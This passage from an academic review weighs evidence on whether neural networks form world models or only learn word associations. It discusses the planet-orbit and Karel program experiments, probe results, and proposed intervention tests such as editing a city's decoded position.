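Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but their procedure supports a more modest conclusion. Each "galaxy" was a random selection of 1,000 points from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so the samples are unlikely to differ systematically. If the predictions follow no simple law, a search for formulas will return a different one each time by chance. The comparison also favored the simple method, which had the masses as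 input. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so no network could infer that mass from the path. The researchers partly corrected for this by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal the masses, and got another wrong law, in which the force falls off exponentially with distance.

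A small test of three leading language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had similar results. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome", and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although these models can state Newton's law of gravitation. Being able to state a law doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it when the prompt doesn't mention it.

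### What changed the result

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the design of the planet experiment caused the failure. They changed three things.

Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token with its own random starting vector. Two neighbouring intervals were as unrelated at the start as two on opposite sides of the sun, so the network had to learn the geometry of space from scratch. It learned only part of it. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the token vectors of the original network, the R² for each coordinate was about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. In small experiments with sine waves, the unexplained variance followed

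$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}} ,$$

where *V* is the number of intervals and *D* the number of training tokens. With the same data, halving the number of intervals removes about 60% of the unexplained variance. Liu and colleagues went further and used the coordinates themselves as input, so that the network didn't have to learn the map.

With continuous coordinates, small errors accumulated as the network predicted one step after another, until the planet crashed into the sun or flew away. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found they worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which teaches the network to correct for errors in its own earlier predictions. With a moderate amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens.

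Still, the network did not become Newtonian until they also limited how much of the past it could use. Newton's law needs only the present position and velocity, and two successive positions are enough to estimate both. The table shows how well linear probes recovered the force and the shape of the orbit, with approximate R² at the best layer:

| Positions available to the network | Gravitational force | Parameters of the ellipse |
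|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network is given a hundred past positions, it apparently fits an ellipse to the path so far and continues it, as Kepler might have done. A network given only two positions cannot fit an ellipse so easily, and its activations contain the force. The network given a hundred made better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore have favored the one with the poorer representation of the force.

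The reply shows that the original failure was not an inevitable result of training transformers to predict. It doesn't show that the new network would pass the original test, since Liu and colleagues used linear probes and did not repeat the inductive bias probe or the fine-tuning on forces. Their world was also simpler, with one planet, one fixed sun and one time step. And the high score for force may be less of a discovery than it looks. For short time steps Δ*t*, a planet with acceleration *a* obeys

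$$x_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,x_{\text{now}} - x_{\text{previous}} + a\,(\Delta t)^2 .$$

The acceleration, and with it the force per unit of mass, is therefore close to a weighted sum of the network's two inputs and its output. A linear probe could recover it from any network that predicts well from two positions and keeps those positions in its later layers. It is not clear that such a model of force would be emergent by the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed. If researchers intervened on the force in the activations and the planet's predicted path then curved accordingly, that would be better evidence than the R².

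### From one structure to the next

These experiments give reasons to doubt that each structure decoded from a network is a sign of a larger whole, as the argument from many structures assumes. On that argument, a network with a good map and a good timeline probably has the rest of a world model too. But the taxi network trained on shortest routes represented the current intersection excellently and still lost its way after a few detours. The planet network predicted positions almost perfectly and had a rough map of space, but it did not generalise in terms of force.

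The ellipse and the force are an even clearer case, because both belong to one system and each can be calculated from the same few observations. Latitude and year of death are much less closely connected. If a network can represent the ellipse almost perfectly and the force noticeably less well, then finding the map and the timeline together is little evidence that the network also has rules for how places and people change.

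A network's failure to recover one structure is equally poor evidence that it lacks the others. The Keplerian network has a good, compact model of orbits, even if it isn't Newton's. Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, whatever form its rules for flipping discs take.

This also limits how far Whewell's standard example supports the argument. Newton's law gained support by explaining Kepler's laws together with many other facts. The Keplerian network predicts orbits without that law, and training for accuracy did not require it to learn it. Even if a single hypothesis would explain everything researchers have decoded from a network, the network may contain only the separate regularities.

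## Which experiments would separate the two explanations?

On ordinary text, we would expect a network to form a map whether it has a world model or has only learned word associations, because people write about neighbouring places in similar words. To separate the two explanations, researchers could look for places whose word associations suggest the wrong location, or change what the network represents and see which answers change.

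The surface-statistics explanation also has to be definite enough to make predictions. In its simple version, every word or name has fixed associations, and a text's associations are the sum of those of its words. In a richer version, the network adjusts the associations to the context, so that "Paris, Texas" is no longer associated with France. Most of the tests below distinguish a world model well from the simple version and less well from the richer one.

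### Places described in misleading words

Barenholtz proposes testing items whose described location or date differs from what their names and the words around them suggest, but reports no results. One item might be "a restaurant in Lima where a chef from Osaka serves ramen and sake". Researchers would train a location probe on ordinary place names and apply it to the activation at the end of the description. If the network represents the restaurant's location, the probe should predict somewhere near Lima. If the activation only combines the words' associations, the probe should predict Japan or somewhere between Japan and Peru. The same test would work for dates, using an item such as a 2015 novel about the court of Henry VIII, where most of the words are associated with the Tudor period.

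Pairs of phrases that use the same words in different roles would be a stricter test. "A chef from Lima who works in Osaka" and "a chef from Osaka who works in Lima" have the same average of static word vectors, so no probe could distinguish them using that average alone.

The main confound is grammar. A network may have learned that the place after "works in" matters more than the place after "from", and pass on the associations of the right city. Success would then rule out averaging but not context-sensitive associations. The description could make this shortcut harder to use by leaving the place unnamed, so that the network has to work it out. For example, a ship that sails 3,000 km due west from Lisbon ends up at about 44° west, in the middle of the Atlantic, although the only place named is in Portugal. A failure here would be hard to interpret, because a network might have a good map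 and still be unable to do the calculation.

Sofroniew and colleagues' work on emotions already includes similar scenarios, in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost constant. Barenholtz thinks that such scenarios, together with steering, are most likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

### Artificial worlds in which text and layout disagree

Researchers can also build the disagreement into the training data. They might invent a country of 400 towns and generate some sentences that state distances and directions between towns, and others that report football matches in a league that mostly pairs towns from opposite ends of the country. With enough match reports, the co-occurrence table would imply a layout quite unlike the true one, which researchers could confirm by computing static vectors from the same text. A network trained on the text should have the league's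 layout if it learns only which names occur together. If it learns a world model, it should have the true layout and use it to answer questions about towns that the text never mentions together.

A network has to predict both fixtures and distances, so it has good reason to learn both layouts. Finding the league in its activations would therefore not show that it lacks a map. Researchers would have to change each layout separately and see which one affects the network's answers about distance. They would also have to control for indirect associations. The circle of months remained after the co-occurrences between months were removed, because other seasonal words preserved it, so controlling only for how often the towns' names occur together would not be enough.

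No one seems to have run this test. Park's networks come closest. They learned from questions about groups of cities that appear to have been sampled without regard to location. If so, neighbouring cities occurred in the same question no more often than distant ones. The networks still formed maps, so a network can recover a layout from facts about it even if neighbours don't tend to occur together. But co-occurrence in Park's data was mostly uninformative about the true layout and did not contradict it. It carried some information because remote cities appeared alongside larger distances.

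In the network trained on angles, the probe's R² began to rise slightly before the answers improved, and the layout was largely fixed after the first 15% of training, while accuracy kept rising. This timing also suggests that the network first formed a map and then learned to use it, though timing alone cannot establish this.

### The same program with a different meaning

A probe trained on true positions may supply some of the structure itself. Jin and Rinard (2023) tested for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a network with 350 million parameters on programs for Karel, a robot that moves around an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and markers. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after the program ran, followed by the program. The programs had six to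 ten commands, and the text never showed the grid between commands. Given new pairs of grids, the network wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

Jin and Rinard then probed for the robot's state after each command: its position relative to the start, its direction, and whether it faced an obstacle. The average accuracy was 63% for a linear probe and 82% for the largest nonlinear one. In the second half of training, probe accuracy closely tracked the network's growing ability to write correct programs.

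However, the activations might contain only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to carry them out. Jin and Rinard call this the *syntactic record* hypothesis. To test it, they kept the programs and the activations but gave the commands new meanings. One version swapped left and right, and the other reassigned all five commands, so that "turn right", for example, meant "move forward". They then trained new probes to predict, from the same activations, where the robot would be under the new meanings. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the original ones.

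| Probe | Original meanings (%) | Left and right exchanged (%) | All commands reassigned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Nonlinear, one layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Nonlinear, two layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the network itself represents the robot's state. Random labels like Hewitt and Liang's would not have tested this, because such labels destroy the way commands combine into a program.

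The right-hand column probably exaggerates the effect. Under the original meanings, two of the five commands only put down or pick up markers, which doesn't affect anything the probes had to predict. After the reassignment, every command turns or moves the robot, so the new states are harder to compute even from a perfect list. Exchanging left and right is a fairer comparison, and the loss there is only 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points. Part of that loss may come from the prompt, which shows where the robot ends up under the original meanings. A network that just copied this information would also help the original probe more than the new one. The results are still good evidence that the activations hold more than a list of commands, but Jin and Rinard did not change the represented state to test whether the network uses it.

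The scrambled map of countries suggested earlier would test the two explanations, especially if researchers also tried it on static vectors. Exchanging east and west on a map of the Earth would not be enough, because a linear probe would only need to reverse the sign of some weights.

### Moving Lisbon

Suppose researchers change a city's decoded position inside a network and then ask several different questions about the city. If all the answers depend on one represented position, they should all change to fit the new one. (The inductive bias probe looks for a shared state by teaching a network new tasks. Here researchers change the state directly.)

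One experiment, which nobody has done, would start with a network that answers all the questions below correctly and change its representation of Lisbon's position from 39° north, 9° west to 39° south, 39° west. The new position is in an empty part of the South Atlantic because an edit aimed at Buenos Aires might just bring in everything people write about Buenos Aires.

| Question about Lisbon | Before | After, if the answers use the new position |
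|---|---|---|
| Distance to Madrid | 500 km | 9,500 km |
| Distance to Cape Town | 8,600 km | 5,100 km |
| Distance to Buenos Aires | 9,600 km | 1,800 km |
| Direction from Buenos Aires | northeast | east-southeast |
| Local time in January when it is noon in London | noon | about 9 a.m. |
| Coldest month | January | July or August |
| Main language | Portuguese | Portuguese |
| Year of the great earthquake | 1755 | 1755 |

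On the surface-statistics explanation, the edit strengthens Lisbon's association with words typical of southern and western places. The coldest month might well change to July, since texts about southern places often describe July as a winter month. But the network probably learned the distance to Madrid from texts about the two cities, so more southern vocabulary would not lead it to answer 9,500 km. Some answers should therefore change more than others, and they should imply different positions for Lisbon. The language might also change, although the new position does not require it.

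This test is demanding because the answers have to be consistent with each other. The distances to Madrid and Cape Town leave only two possible points on the globe, and the distance to Buenos Aires determines which is correct. That location then fixes the direction, the time difference and the coldest month. Unlike a map and a timeline, these answers all depend on the same location, so they can be checked against each other, as Perrin's measurements could.

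The main confound is that an edit may change more or less than researchers intend. Because "Lisbon" is still in the prompt, later layers may get the original position from other tokens, so a failure might only mean that the edit was incomplete. A large edit might also damage the activation, so researchers would need to compare it with random changes of the same size and check that answers such as the year of the earthquake stay correct. Large edits don't always do harm. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* reports that steering the represented release date of a work had very little effect on whether the model completed the prompt with a valid year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

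### What interventions have found

*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) reports the only experiment of this kind on real geography. The researchers edited the positions of cities in two small language models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). The models' geography was rather poor to begin with. Kendall's τ between distances separating countries in the activations and distances on the globe averaged only about 0.2. The researchers trained probes for latitude and longitude, then changed a city's activation in small steps that reduced the probe's error, which moved the city's decoded position towards the true one. They also tried steps in the opposite direction.

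The researchers first tested the edits on a classifier they had trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. With GPT-Neo, the classifier's accuracy rose steadily as the decoded positions approached the true ones and fell as they moved away, while random noise made no difference. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not enough to change the classifier's answer.

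Chen and colleagues then tested GPT-Neo's predictions by giving it a city's name followed by "is located in the country of". Eighty editing steps towards the city's true position raised next-word accuracy by 0.0018, or about one more correct answer in 550. Eighty steps away from it reduced accuracy to nearly zero. On average, edits towards the true position raised the odds of the correct word by about 1%, while edits away from it divided the odds by about 10,000. They suggest that GPT-Neo was already doing about as well as it could, so more accurate positions helped little.

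The large effect is less convincing than it looks. Steps away from the true position can continue indefinitely, so they may simply have disrupted the activations, and the researchers describe the comparison with random noise only for the classifier. Steps towards the true position use the true coordinates, so they may add information that the model did not have. A country is also the easiest answer to get from regional associations. The results show that the activations along the probe's directions affect predictions about countries, but not that the model uses them as a map.

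Tehenan and colleagues found a much stronger effect in their synthetic scenes. They isolated three directions for the spatial relations between objects, added one to the activation at the last token, and checked whether the model then named the corresponding relation. They ran 100 trials for each relation, and for *above* the edit worked every time. They conclude that the model uses the spatial representation, but a vector added at the last token might only make the word "above" more probable, without moving any object in the represented scene. Asking about a different pair of objects would help to exclude this. If a cup is above a plate and the plate is above a tray, an edit that moves the cup below the tray should also change the answer about the cup and the plate.

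*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* tested interventions on a model that had to follow a series of movements. Replacing activations in the middle layers with those for a different spatial state shifted the outputs towards the path that fits the new state, most strongly in layers 14 to 18. Removing the main spatial features reduced accuracy by 29% on orientation tasks and 14.5% on the movement task, while removing non-spatial features had almost no effect. The study also found that spatial features differ between tasks, so the Lisbon test could easily have a mixed result, because a model might use different representations of position for different kinds of question.

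The best example of an intervention with joint predictions comes from a study of family trees. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models short prompts stating, for instance, that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, then asked about relationships that followed from these statements. Sufficiently large models answered reliably for most kinds of relation, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. The models had no useful associations with these strings from training, so they must have got the relationships from the prompt.

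Qin and colleagues then replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a similar prompt, in which Eve's mother was Daisy. If a model attaches the fact "has mother Daisy" to Eve, it should still treat Daisy as Eve's mother. If it keeps an abstract family tree and attaches names to places in it, Eve should take Beth's place and become Alice's daughter. The models treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter, and still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter. This one edit changed several answers consistently, as the Lisbon test requires.

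But Qin and colleagues also found that the models stored relationships mainly as separate links between pairs, which they combined when a question required it, rather than as positions in a single coordinate system. If models store geography in the same way, moving Lisbon's decoded position would leave its stored link with Madrid unchanged. The test would then fail even if the model had a usable representation of how places are related, so failure would be evidence against a shared map but not against every kind of world model.

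### Structures chosen in advance

Researchers usually decode a structure first and ask afterwards whether word associations could have produced it. It would be better to start with a written list of structures and a score for each. They could then try to recover every structure from static vectors that match the network as closely as possible, with the same training text, names, number of dimensions and kind of probe. The structures that these vectors fail to recover can help separate the two explanations. If the network has only associations, it should fail on them too, or do better only by sorting items into the right country or century. If it has a world model, it should recover those that follow from what it models, such as which of two small towns in one country is farther north.

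Researchers have to list the structures they will look for before they start testing, because a long search will usually produce a false success. If they run independent tests for 20 structures, each with a 5% chance of a false success, the probability of at least one false success is 64%.

The main confound is that the baseline may be too weak. In the work on pain, an independent review found that simple lexical baselines scored at most 0.73 at separating pain sentences from controls, and concluded that the separation was not lexical. Barenholtz's averaged word vectors later scored at least 0.85 on the same sentences. Memorisation is another problem, because many web pages give a town's coordinates and a network might have learned them without either a map or regional associations.

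The closest result so far comes from Barenholtz, who removed country membership and everything averaged word vectors can predict, and found that Llama-2-7B's activations still order places within countries. Adding the word vectors to the activations raised R² by no more than 0.01, so the activations already contain almost everything useful in the vectors, along with some finer geography. But he did not repeat the removal with the better entity vectors, and he presents it as an analysis of what the two representations share, not as a test announced in advance. Missing continents don't help separate the explanations, because the language models and the static vectors all failed on them.

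### When both explanations predict the same results

Someone who favours the surface-statistics explanation can answer each of these tests with a richer account of the statistics. If the probe puts the restaurant in Lima, the network has learned how "in" changes the associations of a description. If Lisbon's distances all change together, it has learned how distances in text depend on one another. A complete account would give the probability of every possible next token after every possible text:

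$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) .$$

These probabilities determine how likely a model is to give any answer to any question, including questions about imaginary ships. A perfect world model used to predict the same text would produce the same probabilities. We could then separate the two explanations only by testing how the network computes its answers, not by examining what it writes.

A network could not store the statistics of text as a list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible texts of only 20 tokens, while Llama-2-7B has about seven billion weights. The network has to compress the statistics, and an efficient way to compress text about places may be to represent where they are. "Rich text statistics" and "world model" might then describe the same mechanism. To keep the two explanations distinct, defenders of surface statistics have to say in advance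 which computations their explanation excludes. Defenders of world models also have to say what theirs rules out, because "the network has a local model" could be used to explain almost any failure.

An empirical question would remain about whether the network uses one compact state or many local rules, and interventions could help to answer it. A philosophical question would also remain. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that an internal structure may match the world only because it matches something else that does. For example, a network's map might match patterns of word use that match geography, and those patterns might explain the network's behaviour more directly.

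According to Williams, most philosophers who base representation on such matches also require that the system's use of the match explain its success, which should depend on how closely the internal structure resembles the real one. The usual example is the place cells in a rat's brain. Their connections mirror the distances between places, and on several theories the rat uses them to plan routes. Chen and colleagues' classifier has a relationship of this form, since it became less accurate as the decoded positions moved away from the true ones.

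Whether the network's resemblance to the world explains its success depends on what counts as its task. If the task is to name the right country, a match with real geography explains the success. If the task is only to continue a text as people would, a match with word use explains the success just as well, because people usually name the right country. Williams thinks it is a real possibility that language models represent the world and not only text, but that those who claim this must show that the models perform the right sort of task.

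### The tests and their predictions

In the table, "associations only" means the simple version of the surface-statistics explanation. A rich enough version could predict the same results as a world model in every row.

| Test | Prediction with a world model | Prediction with associations only | Main confound | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions whose words point to the wrong place or date | The probe finds the described place or date | The probe finds the place or date that the words suggest | Grammar may select the right associations | None for places or dates |
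| Artificial text in which co-occurrence contradicts the layout | Answers follow the true layout | Answers follow co-occurrence | The network may learn both layouts | No direct test; maps form when co-occurrence is largely uninformative |
| New meanings for the same programs | Original states are easier to decode | Original and new states are about equally easy to decode | New states may be harder to compute, and the prompt shows the original outcome | Accuracy falls by 1.7 to 12.4 points |
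| Moving a city's decoded position | Distance, direction, time and climate all fit the new position | Answers change unevenly and imply different positions | The edit may be incomplete, or may import or damage other information | Only country answers tested; joint changes found for family trees |
| Structures chosen in advance that matched static vectors miss | The network recovers those that follow from its model | The network misses them too, or only sorts groups better | The baseline may be too weak, or the network may have memorised the facts | No test announced in advance; some order within countries remains after removing word averages |
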